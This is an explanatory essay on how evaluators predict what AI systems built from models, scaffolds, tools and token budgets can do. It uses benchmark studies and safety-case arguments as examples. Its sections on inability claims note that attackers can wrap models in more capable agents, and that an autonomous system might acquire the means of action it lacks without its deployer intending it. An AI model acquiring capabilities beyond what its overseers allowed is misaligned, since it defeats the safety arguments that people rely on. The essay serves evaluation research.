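# Predicting what an assembled AI system can do from tests of its parts

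## Composed AI systems and the claims made about them

An AI system in everyday use is usually assembled from several parts. At its centre is a language model, a trained network that takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software around the model gives it the task, carries out the actions it requests and ends the run when time or money runs out. Users and regulators care about what the whole system can do, but scores are often published under the model's name alone, and a developer may have tested only some combinations of the model, software and tools. People therefore use scores measured on parts of a system to predict what the whole system will be able to do. A company does this when it chooses a coding assistant, and so does an AI developer when it argues that nobody could turn its new model into a working cyberweapon.

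### One coding agent, one task

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a convenient example. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows it through a small job, in which a programmer types "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md". The README is the file that introduces a software project.

Before sending that sentence to the model, Codex puts other text in front of it: instructions written for the particular model in use, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and whether it may use the network, any standing instructions from the programmer, and the name of the working folder. The model's first output is a request to run a command that prints the README. The model can only emit text, so Codex runs the command, appends the printed file to the earlier text, and sends it all back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times within one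 job. It ends when the model emits a message to the programmer instead of another request, in this case a report that it has added a diagram of the client/server architecture.

The *model* is the trained network together with the setting for how much reasoning it does before answering. The *scaffold*, which many authors call a "harness", is the software around the model that builds its context, passes on its tool calls, handles errors and applies the stopping rule. A *tool* is any program the model can call, such as the command line, a search engine, a solver or a proof checker. The *budget* is the limit on steps, time or money. Ark, a small teaching agent built by Valente in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), has a central loop of 18 lines of code, one of which caps the number of rounds. At the cap, Ark stops with an error, even if the model needed only one more step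 to finish. SuperCoder, the coding agent in *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), has both a turn limit and a 30-minute time limit.

A *configuration* is one specific combination of model or models, scaffold, tools and budget. *Code Isn't Memory* compares two configurations of SuperCoder that differ only in two code-search tools. Few comparisons are that well controlled. Codex, for example, has separate instructions for separate models, so swapping the model also changes part of the scaffold's text.

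The scaffold relays messages and also affects how the model behaves. A model retains nothing between calls, so at step 200 it has only what the scaffold has sent it again. Once the conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and the model loses any detail that version omits. The wording of the scaffold's instructions also matters. Early in Ark's development, the model sometimes proposed changes to files it had never opened. Valente responded by changing only the scaffold, adding an instruction to read a file before editing it.

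### What one score can support

A *system score* is the result of testing a complete configuration. A *component score* is a result meant to describe one part, such as a model's score in a fixed scaffold. The two differ in how people use the number. A model can't be run on a task of this kind without some scaffold, so every component score for a model on such a task is also a system score.

In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same scaffold, with the same tools and budget, the gap supports the claim that one model did better than the other under that configuration. If each team tuned its own scaffold, the scores compare two complete systems, and the gap may not come from the models at all.

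Readers tend to drop the words "under that configuration", which leads to wrong claims about the model. A scaffold that suits some models better than others can change their ranking, whereas *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that one that raises every model's score equally leaves the ranking intact. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found that changing only the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 28 percentage points on a benchmark for general assistants, and it calls such scores "scaffold-conditional point estimates, not model properties".

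A claim about one fixed system is much easier to support, because it describes the same system that was tested. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe that people read a single agent score as a fact about the model, as a sign of the field's progress and as a fact about the agent, and argue that only the last reading is well defined. But such a claim is narrow, because adding a tool or rewriting an instruction makes a new configuration that the old score does not describe. A good system score also does not show which part was responsible for it. Zhu and colleagues compare it to a Formula 1 lap time, which depends on the driver, tyres and strategy as much as on the engine.

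A claim about every system that someone could build around the model differs in kind, because it covers scaffolds that nobody has written. Zhu and colleagues come nearest to such a claim with a test across a list of conditions declared in advance, reported as a range from the lowest score to the highest, but they concede that no finite list covers all deployments. People outside the developer could also build these systems. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, note that an attacker with technical skill could use off-the-shelf software to wrap a model in an agent, and that the agent could be more capable than the attacker working with the model directly.

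Official guidance also puts models and systems under one label. The title of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks mentions only language models, but the announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes practices for "language models and AI agent systems".

### The inability claim

An *inability claim* is a claim that a model or system cannot do some harmful task. Developers use inability claims to argue that release is safe. These claims are attractive because they don't require trust in safeguards or in the model's good behaviour. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected inability claims to support early safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable.

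The conclusion of a safety case is usually very broad. In *Safety Cases* (2024), it covers "any realistic deployment setting", including one in which the developer has published the model and removed every restriction. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a system is incapable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Both claims cover every system someone could build, but the evidence can only come from a handful of configurations.

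In its barest form the argument goes like this:

1. The developer tested the parts on tasks that stand in for the harmful one: the model alone, say, then the model with a scaffold, then the model with a tool.
2. Each test gave a score below the danger threshold.
3. Therefore the assembled system cannot do the harmful task.

Line 3 does not follow from the observations in lines 1 and 2 without the further premise that parts which score low separately also score low together. More tests of the separate parts will not establish this premise, because it is about how the parts combine. Line 3 also assumes that the stand-in tasks resemble the real one, a separate problem that evaluators discuss at length.

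The premise can be true. If a task depends on a fact that neither the model nor the tools can supply, adding a scaffold will not provide it. But in that case the premise is supported by knowledge of the task, which the developer should state and defend.

Published templates are more careful than the bare form of the argument. Goemans and colleagues break a claim about cyber risk into smaller claims, and attach to each breakdown a side-claim that the pieces cover the whole. At the top level, where the pieces are domains of risk such as cyber and biological weapons, the side-claim must also say that risks acceptable one by one remain acceptable in aggregate. For their introductory example, they presume this in a footnote. The inference from pieces to whole has the same form as it does for components, although risks are not components. Lower in the breakdown, they say the argument could fail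 because of interaction effects, since scores aggregated within or between sets of tasks may not represent the full breadth of real-world capability.

They also require serious *elicitation*, an evaluator's effort to get the best performance out of a model. The most demanding elicitation includes tools, scaffolds and further training on relevant data. A developer who does all that has tested assembled systems, probably strong ones, and no longer needs the premise about combination for those systems. The developer still needs it for systems that other people will assemble later, and there has to argue that its own best effort is close to anyone's best effort. *Safety Cases* includes this step in the standard argument, requiring testers to be "sufficiently competitive with users" at finding dangerous strategies. An inability that depends on missing tools is especially fragile. *Towards evaluations-based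 safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) warns that a highly autonomous system could acquire the missing means of action without its deployer intending it.

The same gap appears in tests of how models tend to behave, as opposed to what they can do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise evaluators who ask a model how it would act in an imagined scenario and infer from its answer how an agent built on that model will act in a real one. They call the unstated premise of this inference "scaffold-generalization" and regard its truth as an open empirical question.

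### Interaction, and the scale it depends on

Whether low-scoring parts can make a high-scoring whole is partly a matter of arithmetic. Take an invented example. A model solves 2% of a set of hard tasks bare, 6% with a scaffold, 10% with a tool and 30% with both. ("Bare" has to mean the least software that lets the model attempt a task at all, because even a tool call needs some program to pass it on.)

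| | Without tool | With tool |
|---|---|---|
| Without scaffold | 2% | 10% |
| With scaffold | 6% | 30% |

In the top row the tool adds 8 percentage points. In the bottom row it adds 24. An *interaction* is what remains of a system score after the effects of the separate parts have been added up, and in a two-by-two table it is the difference between those two differences: 24 − 8 = 16 points. Reading down the columns gives the same answer, since the scaffold adds 4 points without the tool and 20 with it. (Analysts who subtract average effects over the whole table attribute 4 points, plus or minus, to each of the four cells. It is the same interaction under another convention.)

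Real tables show the same pattern. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared two scaffolds on a benchmark of 500 software tasks, using two of Anthropic's older models. One scaffold solved 95 more tasks than the other with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 51 more with Claude 4 Sonnet, an interaction of 44 tasks.

In the invented example, someone who knew only the three lower scores might add the separate gains to the baseline and predict a fourth score of 2 + 4 + 8 = 14%. The system scores 30%. Its joint gain of 28 points is more than double the 12 points that the parts add separately, and a joint gain larger than the sum of the separate gains is called *super-additive*. This looks like strong evidence that the scaffold and tool together do something that neither does alone.

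Percentages are awkward to add because they have a floor and a ceiling, and near either one a given improvement shows up as fewer points. Statisticians who model success and failure therefore often work in *log-odds*. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 2% chance gives odds of 0.02/0.98, or about 0.020. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a 50% chance, negative below it and positive above it, with no limit in either direction. A sum of log-odds always converts back into a percentage between 0 and 100, whereas a sum of percentages can fall outside that range. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* uses this scale for agent benchmarks.

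| Configuration | Success | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 2% | 0.020 | −3.89 |
| With scaffold | 6% | 0.064 | −2.75 |
| With tool | 10% | 0.111 | −2.20 |
| With both | 30% | 0.429 | −0.85 |

On this scale, the scaffold adds 1.14, the same step that would take a model from 50% to 76%, and the tool adds 1.69. Adding both to the bare model gives −3.89 + 1.14 + 1.69 = −1.06, which converts back to about 26%. This reduces the excess over the forecast from 16 points to about 4. Multiplying leaves no excess, because the scaffold triples the bare success rate, the tool multiplies it by five, and 2% × 3 × 5 is exactly 30%.

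So the same four numbers can be read as a huge super-additive gain, a slight one or none, and a claim of super-additivity is meaningless unless it states the scale. The scale can even change the direction of the interaction. If a model scored 50% bare, 70% with a scaffold, 80% with a tool and 93% with both, the joint result would be below the 100% predicted by adding percentage points but above the 90% predicted by adding log-odds. An interaction does persist across all such scales when scaffold A beats scaffold B with one model and loses to it with another, because no rescaling that preserves the order of scores can make the same scaffold better with both models.

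The scale on which the effects of components add up has to be found case by case, and it isn't always log-odds. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components on a question-answering benchmark, scoring answers on a plain scale from 0 to 1. A formula that simply added the components' effects explained 87% of the variation when it predicted each combination's score from the others. A formula that also included terms for pairs of components explained 75%.

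The choice between adding percentage points and adding log-odds can decide whether an inability claim is accepted. If the danger threshold is 20%, the invented model's scores of 2%, 6% and 10% are all below it. A developer who adds percentage points forecasts 14% for the full system and releases it, while one who adds log-odds forecasts 26% and holds it back. The second developer is right in this example, but the forecast is less secure than the calculation suggests, because it depends heavily on the bare model's score. On a set of 100 tasks, 2% is two successes. If the bare model had solved three tasks and the other scores were unchanged, the log-odds forecast would have been 19%, just under the threshold. If it had solved one, the forecast would have been 41%. If it had solved none, this method would have given no forecast, because zero has no finite log-odds.

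## Measuring how far a change of scaffold moves a model's score

An evaluator can measure the effect of changing scaffolds by keeping the model, tasks and budget fixed, running every task in both scaffold A and scaffold B, and comparing the results task by task. This pairing matters because the same total scores can be strong or weak evidence of a difference. Suppose A solves 50 of 100 tasks and B solves 56. If B solved everything A did plus six more, all six disagreements favour B. If the scaffolds were equally good, six disagreements would all favour the same one only about 3% of the time. If instead A alone solved 20 tasks and B alone solved 26, the difference could easily be due to chance.

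Several of the studies below express their uncertainty with a *bootstrap*. This procedure draws tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the benchmark, then recomputes the difference between the scaffolds' scores. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting differences forms a 95% confidence interval for the true difference.

Holding the budget fixed is hard, because two scaffolds that use the same number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) will usually differ in turns, minutes or dollars. Many scaffolds also include their own tools, so changing the scaffold changes the tools too.

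### Large differences

CORE-Bench asks an agent to reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a public comparison of agents on nine benchmarks. Its team first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, the scaffold that comes with CORE-Bench, and reported a score of 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the team that the model scored far higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The team checked his results and published them in December 2025 as *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, along with figures for three other Claude models.

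| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% | almost −10 |

The post gives no confidence intervals or budgets. The benchmark has roughly 40 tasks, so the gain for Opus 4.5 amounts to about 15 tasks, too many to attribute to chance, but the reversal for Opus 4.1 amounts to only about four. The team also raised the 78% score to 95% by regrading eight answers and dropping a task that depended on a dead web link. This second increase came from correcting the benchmark, so it is not evidence about Claude Code.

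The effect is even larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that an agent must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% in one scaffold, the "Standard harness", and 99.9% in another, the "Provider Adapter". The Standard harness gives every provider's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

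The two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, the best one for each scaffold. At equal settings, the gap is 36 points at the highest effort, 45 at the third-highest, and 80 at low effort, where Astra scores 17.5% in the Standard harness and 98.0% in the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter runs cost less at every setting, so extra spending can't explain the gap. On games that both scaffolds solved at the same setting, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

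News reports soon misled readers by comparing scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

The evidence from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public software tasks, is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues cite scores for Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. They took both numbers from a leaderboard run by Morph, a company that competes on the benchmark. The lower score comes from Scale Labs, which owns the benchmark and runs models in a scaffold called SWE-agent. Quesma (2026) marks the higher score as self-reported.

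According to Joobandi's *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (2026), Augment Code, which sells a rival agent, ran Claude Code with Opus 4.5 on the same 731 tasks and got 49.75%. That would cut the gap from 9.5 points to about four, though Augment Code had no incentive to get a high score for a competitor. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)*, an aggregator's copy of results from February 2026, lists Opus 4.5 in SWE-agent at 51.6%, which is higher than Augment Code's figure for Claude Code. So we can't tell from the published numbers which scaffold is better for this model, let alone by how much.

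The leaderboard team has also compared scaffolds more systematically, in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which reports 21,730 runs. On two benchmarks, the team compared a specialised scaffold with its own general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, another set of software tasks. On the SWE-bench tasks, Zhang and colleagues report gaps between the two scaffolds of 34 points for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and almost 48 for OpenAI's o4-mini.

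On a web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found a ninefold difference in cost between two runs whose accuracy differed by two points. The runs used different models (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) as well as different scaffolds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold.

### A pre-registered comparison

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, the source of the 28-point figure quoted earlier, was the most carefully planned of these studies and recorded its hypotheses before collecting data. It tested five models on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. The baseline was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model thinks, acts and looks at the result. A second scaffold split planning, acting and rating among separate calls to the model. A third had the model write a full plan, which a fresh call then carried out.

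A fault in Anthropic's interface spoiled some of the runs, mostly those using the two more elaborate scaffolds. The 28-point gap, from 56% to 84% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, excludes those runs. If they count as failures, the gap is 14 points.

ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, with a web browser instead of a search tool and a text editor, so comparing them with ReAct measures the combined effect of scaffold and tools. The two elaborate scaffolds, which had identical tools, performed almost equally with Opus, at 1.20 and 1.29 log-odds above ReAct in the paper's regression. The tools may account for some or most of the 28 points.

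In the clean comparison, the scaffold did matter for the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It scored only 22.6% on the easier questions when it had to follow a prewritten plan, clearly below its score with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5's scores varied by 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. These gaps amount to almost no effect, because the study subtracts the lowest of three scores from the highest, and chance alone makes that difference positive.

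### Small differences

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, looked for a scaffold effect in February 2026 and did not find one. Its main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Critics had suggested that METR's general-purpose scaffolds must be much less effective than commercial ones. METR therefore compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, a scaffold that calls the model several times to propose and rate possible actions before taking one.

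The token budget was the same within each pair, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, about an even split, and Codex in 14.5%. METR also read transcripts of tasks on which the commercial scaffolds did unusually badly, and rescored some correct answers that the grader had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. Running Claude Code again with 32 million tokens barely changed the time horizon.

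This is good evidence against a dramatic effect on METR's tasks. It is weaker evidence that the scaffolds are equal, because the share of samples that favour one side does not show how large a difference could have gone undetected. METR's early measurements also suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so each commercial scaffold was compared with what was probably the stronger of METR's two defaults. People usually work alongside Codex and Claude Code, but GPT-5 in Codex had no user in these runs and often ended them by offering further help.

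Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found small differences in success. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. With the same model, success rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points. The largest gap was between 38% and 46%, with MiniMax. Its 95% interval ran from no difference to 18 points, so 50 tasks were too few to rule out an effect that a buyer would care about. (The paper's breakdown of failures gives slightly different counts of solved tasks, which would make the largest gap 10 points.)

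With Qwen, the scaffold Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. OpenCode took only slightly more turns, so the extra tokens came from much longer turns, and perhaps partly from differences in how the scaffolds count. Vats and Golev quote a larger gap for Opus 4.5 on the related Terminal-Bench 2.0, where one scaffold scored 57.8% with 3.9 million input tokens and the other scored 52.1% with 256.9 million. Two systems with similar scores can thus behave very differently under a tight budget.

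A near-zero average effect across a benchmark can also hide a larger effect on the tasks someone cares about. On the eight tasks that required writing a program from scratch, OpenHands-SDK, the third scaffold, succeeded 69% of the time, while the other two each succeeded 38% of the time. These rates are based on only 16 attempts per scaffold.

### What a larger budget does by itself

If scaffold B also lets the model run for longer, the larger budget may explain part of its advantage. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of budget using one simple scaffold throughout. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. They also summarised earlier work when the conversation grew too long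 and let the models submit an answer repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Raised limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |

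The larger gains are very uncertain, and the FrontierMath figure rests on 12 problems. The gains also reflect scoring and feedback as well as additional thinking time. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, and in half the runs the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it.

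The gains on software tasks were small because the token limits were already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%. A scaffold that stops at 1 million tokens would therefore look much worse than an otherwise identical one that continues to 10 million.

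Models solve more cyber tasks when given much larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI later estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% chance of completing a cyber task that takes a human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that task length rises to about 14 hours.

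The effects of token budget and scaffold are hard to separate at this scale. A model can't hold 50 million tokens in its context window at once, so it can only use such a budget inside a scaffold that condenses what came before. AISI therefore says it cannot state precisely how much of the gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the model.

### Why the results disagree

The 36-point gain on CORE-Bench and METR's roughly even result both come from comparing Claude Code with another scaffold. Both used Opus 4.5, so the strength of the model can't explain why the results differ. The difference must come from the tasks, the budgets or the other scaffold.

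The other scaffold is the most likely of these. CORE-Agent, a specialised scaffold, had beaten the general-purpose one in most of the leaderboard's earlier runs. But it dates from a time when the best agents solved about 20% of CORE-Bench, and the leaderboard team suspects that its detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, hold back stronger ones. A baseline that is well tuned to a benchmark can still suit the current model badly. METR's ReAct gives few instructions that could become outdated.

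The team's other hypothesis is that Anthropic's 4.5 models suit Claude Code especially well. On its own, this fits METR's result poorly, because the same match should have helped there too. The hypothesis could still be right if the advantage depends on the kind of task. Nobody has tested this by running CORE-Agent and ReAct side by side on both sets of tasks.

Defects in scaffolds probably account for some of the large gaps. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had met an obstacle, such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file, in about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. METR looked for such faults before comparing scores. Without this check, a comparison may measure how well someone installed each scaffold.

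Scaffolds have more room to differ on longer tasks, because a long run depends more on how the scaffold controls what the model still remembers. AISI finds that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work. Vats and Golev stopped every run after 15 minutes and gave all three scaffolds nearly the same instructions, which removed two possible sources of difference. But length can't be the full explanation, because METR's tasks include long ones and its result was still null.

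Unequal budgets explain less of the score difference between scaffolds than one might expect. METR gave the scaffolds equal token budgets and then checked a larger limit, and on ARC-AGI-3 the better scaffold cost less. It is unclear whether budgets explain the difference on CORE-Bench, because the post does not report the resources either scaffold used.

### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

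Many developers expect scaffolds to matter less as models improve, because a capable model can plan and correct its own mistakes. If they are right, a score from a plain scaffold would become a better predictor of what any system built on the model can do.

Some of the data fit the idea that the choice of scaffold matters less for stronger models. On GAIA's easier questions, with the faulty runs excluded, the gap between the best and worst scaffold falls from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* is another aggregator's copy and so only suggestive, but it shows Opus 4.5 scoring between 77.8% and 79.0% in three scaffolds, while the weaker Sonnet 4.5 ranges from 68.4% to 76.0%. The 100% ceiling does not explain this contrast, because the range in log-odds is still 0.07 for Opus and 0.38 for Sonnet. But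 Qwen3-Coder-Next, which scores lower than either in the same table, varies by less than a point across scaffolds.

Other results suggest the opposite. The GAIA study predicted that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to scaffolds, but on the harder questions the gap was largest for Opus, at 28 points, compared with 26 for Haiku and 22 for Sonnet. The difference in tools also affects these numbers. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 gained more from Claude Code than any of the older models did. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, although they do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

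Zhang and colleagues argue that better models still need a good scaffold. They cite an automated method that rewrote a scaffold for GPT-5.4 and raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. This shows that a strong model can still benefit from a better scaffold, but not whether it benefits as much as a weak one. Astra's results don't show this either, because ARC Prize's announcement gives no Provider Adapter score for an older model.

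Scaffolds can give a model guidance, such as a plan or step-by-step instructions, and access to tools, a longer run or its own earlier reasoning. A stronger model plausibly needs less guidance, and CORE-Agent's instructions may even have become a hindrance. But even a highly skilled model can't use notes that the scaffold has deleted, and a stronger model may lose more performance when that happens. This interpretation fits most of the comparisons above, though none of them was designed to test it.

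A scaffold's effect on one model is a poor predictor of its effect on the next. Switching to Claude Code lowered Opus 4.1's score on CORE-Bench by almost 10 points. Opus 4.5, released about three months after Opus 4.1, scored 42% with the original scaffold. An evaluator who assumed the same loss would have predicted about 32% with Claude Code, but the model scored 78%.

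## Finding where a tool supplies what the model lacks

An evaluator can better predict what a tool will add by first finding which step of a task the model fails. Suppose a task needs an idea and then a long calculation. A model produces the right idea 80% of the time but gets the calculation right only 2% of the time. A solver gets the calculation right 95% of the time but never produces the idea. The model alone succeeds on 0.80 × 0.02 = 1.6% of tasks, and the solver alone on none. Together they succeed on 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%.

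Adding the two scores would have predicted 1.6%, and a forecast in log-odds is impossible because the solver scored zero. The correct forecast multiplies the success rates on the separate steps, which can't be worked out from a score on the whole task. It assumes that the model can pass the calculation to the solver without error, and that the calculation is no harder on the tasks where the model has the idea.

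In this example the solver removes a *bottleneck*, a step whose low success rate limits the success rate of the whole system. A tool can also check the model's answers, so that the model can try many times and submit only an answer that passes. Or a tool can give the model a way to act on knowledge it already has, for instance by letting the model save a program and return to it later.

### The missing step in olympiad geometry

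AlphaGeometry, a 2024 system from Google DeepMind, combines a language model with a *symbolic engine*, which applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra until it has deduced everything it can from the problem statement. Many olympiad proofs also need an extra point that isn't in the problem statement. The engine can't invent one, so the language model proposes a point and the engine tries again. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, the model adds the midpoint of the third side, and the engine finishes the proof.

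In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaGeometry and several partial versions of it on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| System | Problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine, with GPT-4 proposing points | 15 |
| Engine, with human-written rules proposing points | 18 |
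| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

On the 16 problems that defeated the engine, the engine scores zero by definition and GPT-4 scored zero too. AlphaGeometry solved 11 of them.

GPT-4 stands in here for AlphaGeometry's own language model, because the table has no row for that model working alone. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested the successor system's language model alone in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, and it could not write a complete proof without the engine. The new engine alone solved 16 of 50 problems, and the full system solved 42. Six of the 50 could not be expressed in the system's formal language, so the engine attempted and failed 28 problems, of which the full system solved 26.

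With GPT-4, the same engine solved 15 problems, only one more than it solved alone. Someone who tested only that pairing would have concluded that the engine had little to offer a language model. The larger gain required a model trained on about 100 million machine-generated theorems to supply the missing step. But the training did not have to be thorough. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems with a fifth of the data, and Chervonyi and colleagues report that one language model with the new engine solved 27 of 50 after only about 200 million tokens of training. A developer who tests a model only with off-the-shelf tools has not ruled out gains of this kind.

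The missing step can also turn out to be simple to supply. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) dropped the language model and added points at random. With an engine about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, this solved 25 of the 30 problems, and a set of simple rules for choosing points raised the total to 28. The paper also reports that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong. The original comparison correctly showed that AlphaGeometry needed its language model to get from 14 to 25, but a much cruder method could have taken the model's place.

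Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and needs no extra points. Trinh and colleagues had reported that it solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran it and solved 15, even though their software could not express four of the problems. They then ran it alongside the engine, stopping when either program found a proof, and solved 21. Running it alongside AlphaGeometry solved 27.

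Neither program helps the other here, so the pair solves exactly the problems that at least one of them solves alone. You can therefore predict the joint score from the two lists of solved problems without running anything. If you knew only the totals, 14 and 15, the joint score could be anything from 15 to 29. Nobody could have predicted AlphaGeometry's 11 additional problems from such lists, because neither part could solve them alone.

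### How good a checker has to be

If a model is right in 2% of independent attempts and makes 100 attempts, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. With a perfect checker, which accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, the system therefore succeeds about 87% of the time.

Now suppose the checker also accepts 5% of wrong answers, and the system submits the first answer the checker accepts. In 1,000 attempts, the model produces about 20 right answers and 980 wrong ones. The checker accepts all 20 right answers and 49 of the wrong ones, so the system's success rate falls to 20 in 69, or about 29%.

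Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, *t* the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An attempt is then both right and accepted with probability *a* = *tp*, and accepted at all with probability *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*). After *N* attempts, the chance of submitting a right answer is

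(*a*/*s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ].

The part in square brackets is the chance that the checker accepts anything, and it approaches 1 as attempts increase. The fraction *a*/*s* is the share of accepted answers that are right, and it is a ceiling that extra attempts cannot raise. For the 2% model, with a checker that accepts every right answer, the formula gives these results:

| Wrong answers accepted | Success with 100 attempts | Ceiling |
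|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 84% | 95% |
| 1% | 64% | 67% |
| 5% | 29% | 29% |
| 20% | 9% | 9% |

Rejecting right answers does less damage. If the checker rejects half of them but never accepts a wrong one, the success rate with 100 attempts is 63%, and doubling the attempts brings it back to 87%.

The formula can also be used to predict how the same checker would work with another model. When attempts are plentiful, the odds that a submission is right are the model's own odds multiplied by *t*/*f*, which is 20 for the checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers. This checker would raise the share of right answers from 2% to 29% for one model and from 20% to 83% for another. These gains are 27 and 63 percentage points, but both equal 3.0 in log-odds. Adding log-odds therefore gives the right forecast here, provided that the checker's error rates are the same for both models and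 every task is equally hard.

Tasks vary in difficulty. Iyengar cites a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that solves problems from the MATH benchmark in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer 96% of the time. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. A model that scores 2% could have a 2% chance on every task, or it could always solve 2% of the tasks and never solve the rest. With 100 attempts per task and a perfect checker, the first model would score 87% and the second would still score 2%. An evaluator can tell these cases apart only by running each task many times.

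The checker's error rate needs the same care, because it depends partly on which model's answers it checks. On three coding benchmarks, Iyengar found that unit tests, small programs that check code, accept a larger share of wrong answers from stronger models. An error rate measured on an old model's mistakes may therefore be too low for a new model. Having several language models judge each answer doesn't necessarily help. On one mathematics benchmark, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight judges.

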